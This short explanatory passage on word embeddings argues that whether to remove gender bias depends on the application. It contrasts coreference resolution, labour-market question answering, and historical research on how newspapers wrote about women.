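The right standard therefore depends on what the vectors are for. A coreference system should link "he" and "she" to "the surgeon" equally well, so it makes sense to remove the effect of gender from its training text. A model that answers questions about the labour market needs to reflect the fact that most nurses are women. Historians who use embeddings to study how a newspaper wrote about women should not correct the text, since the bias is what they want to measure.
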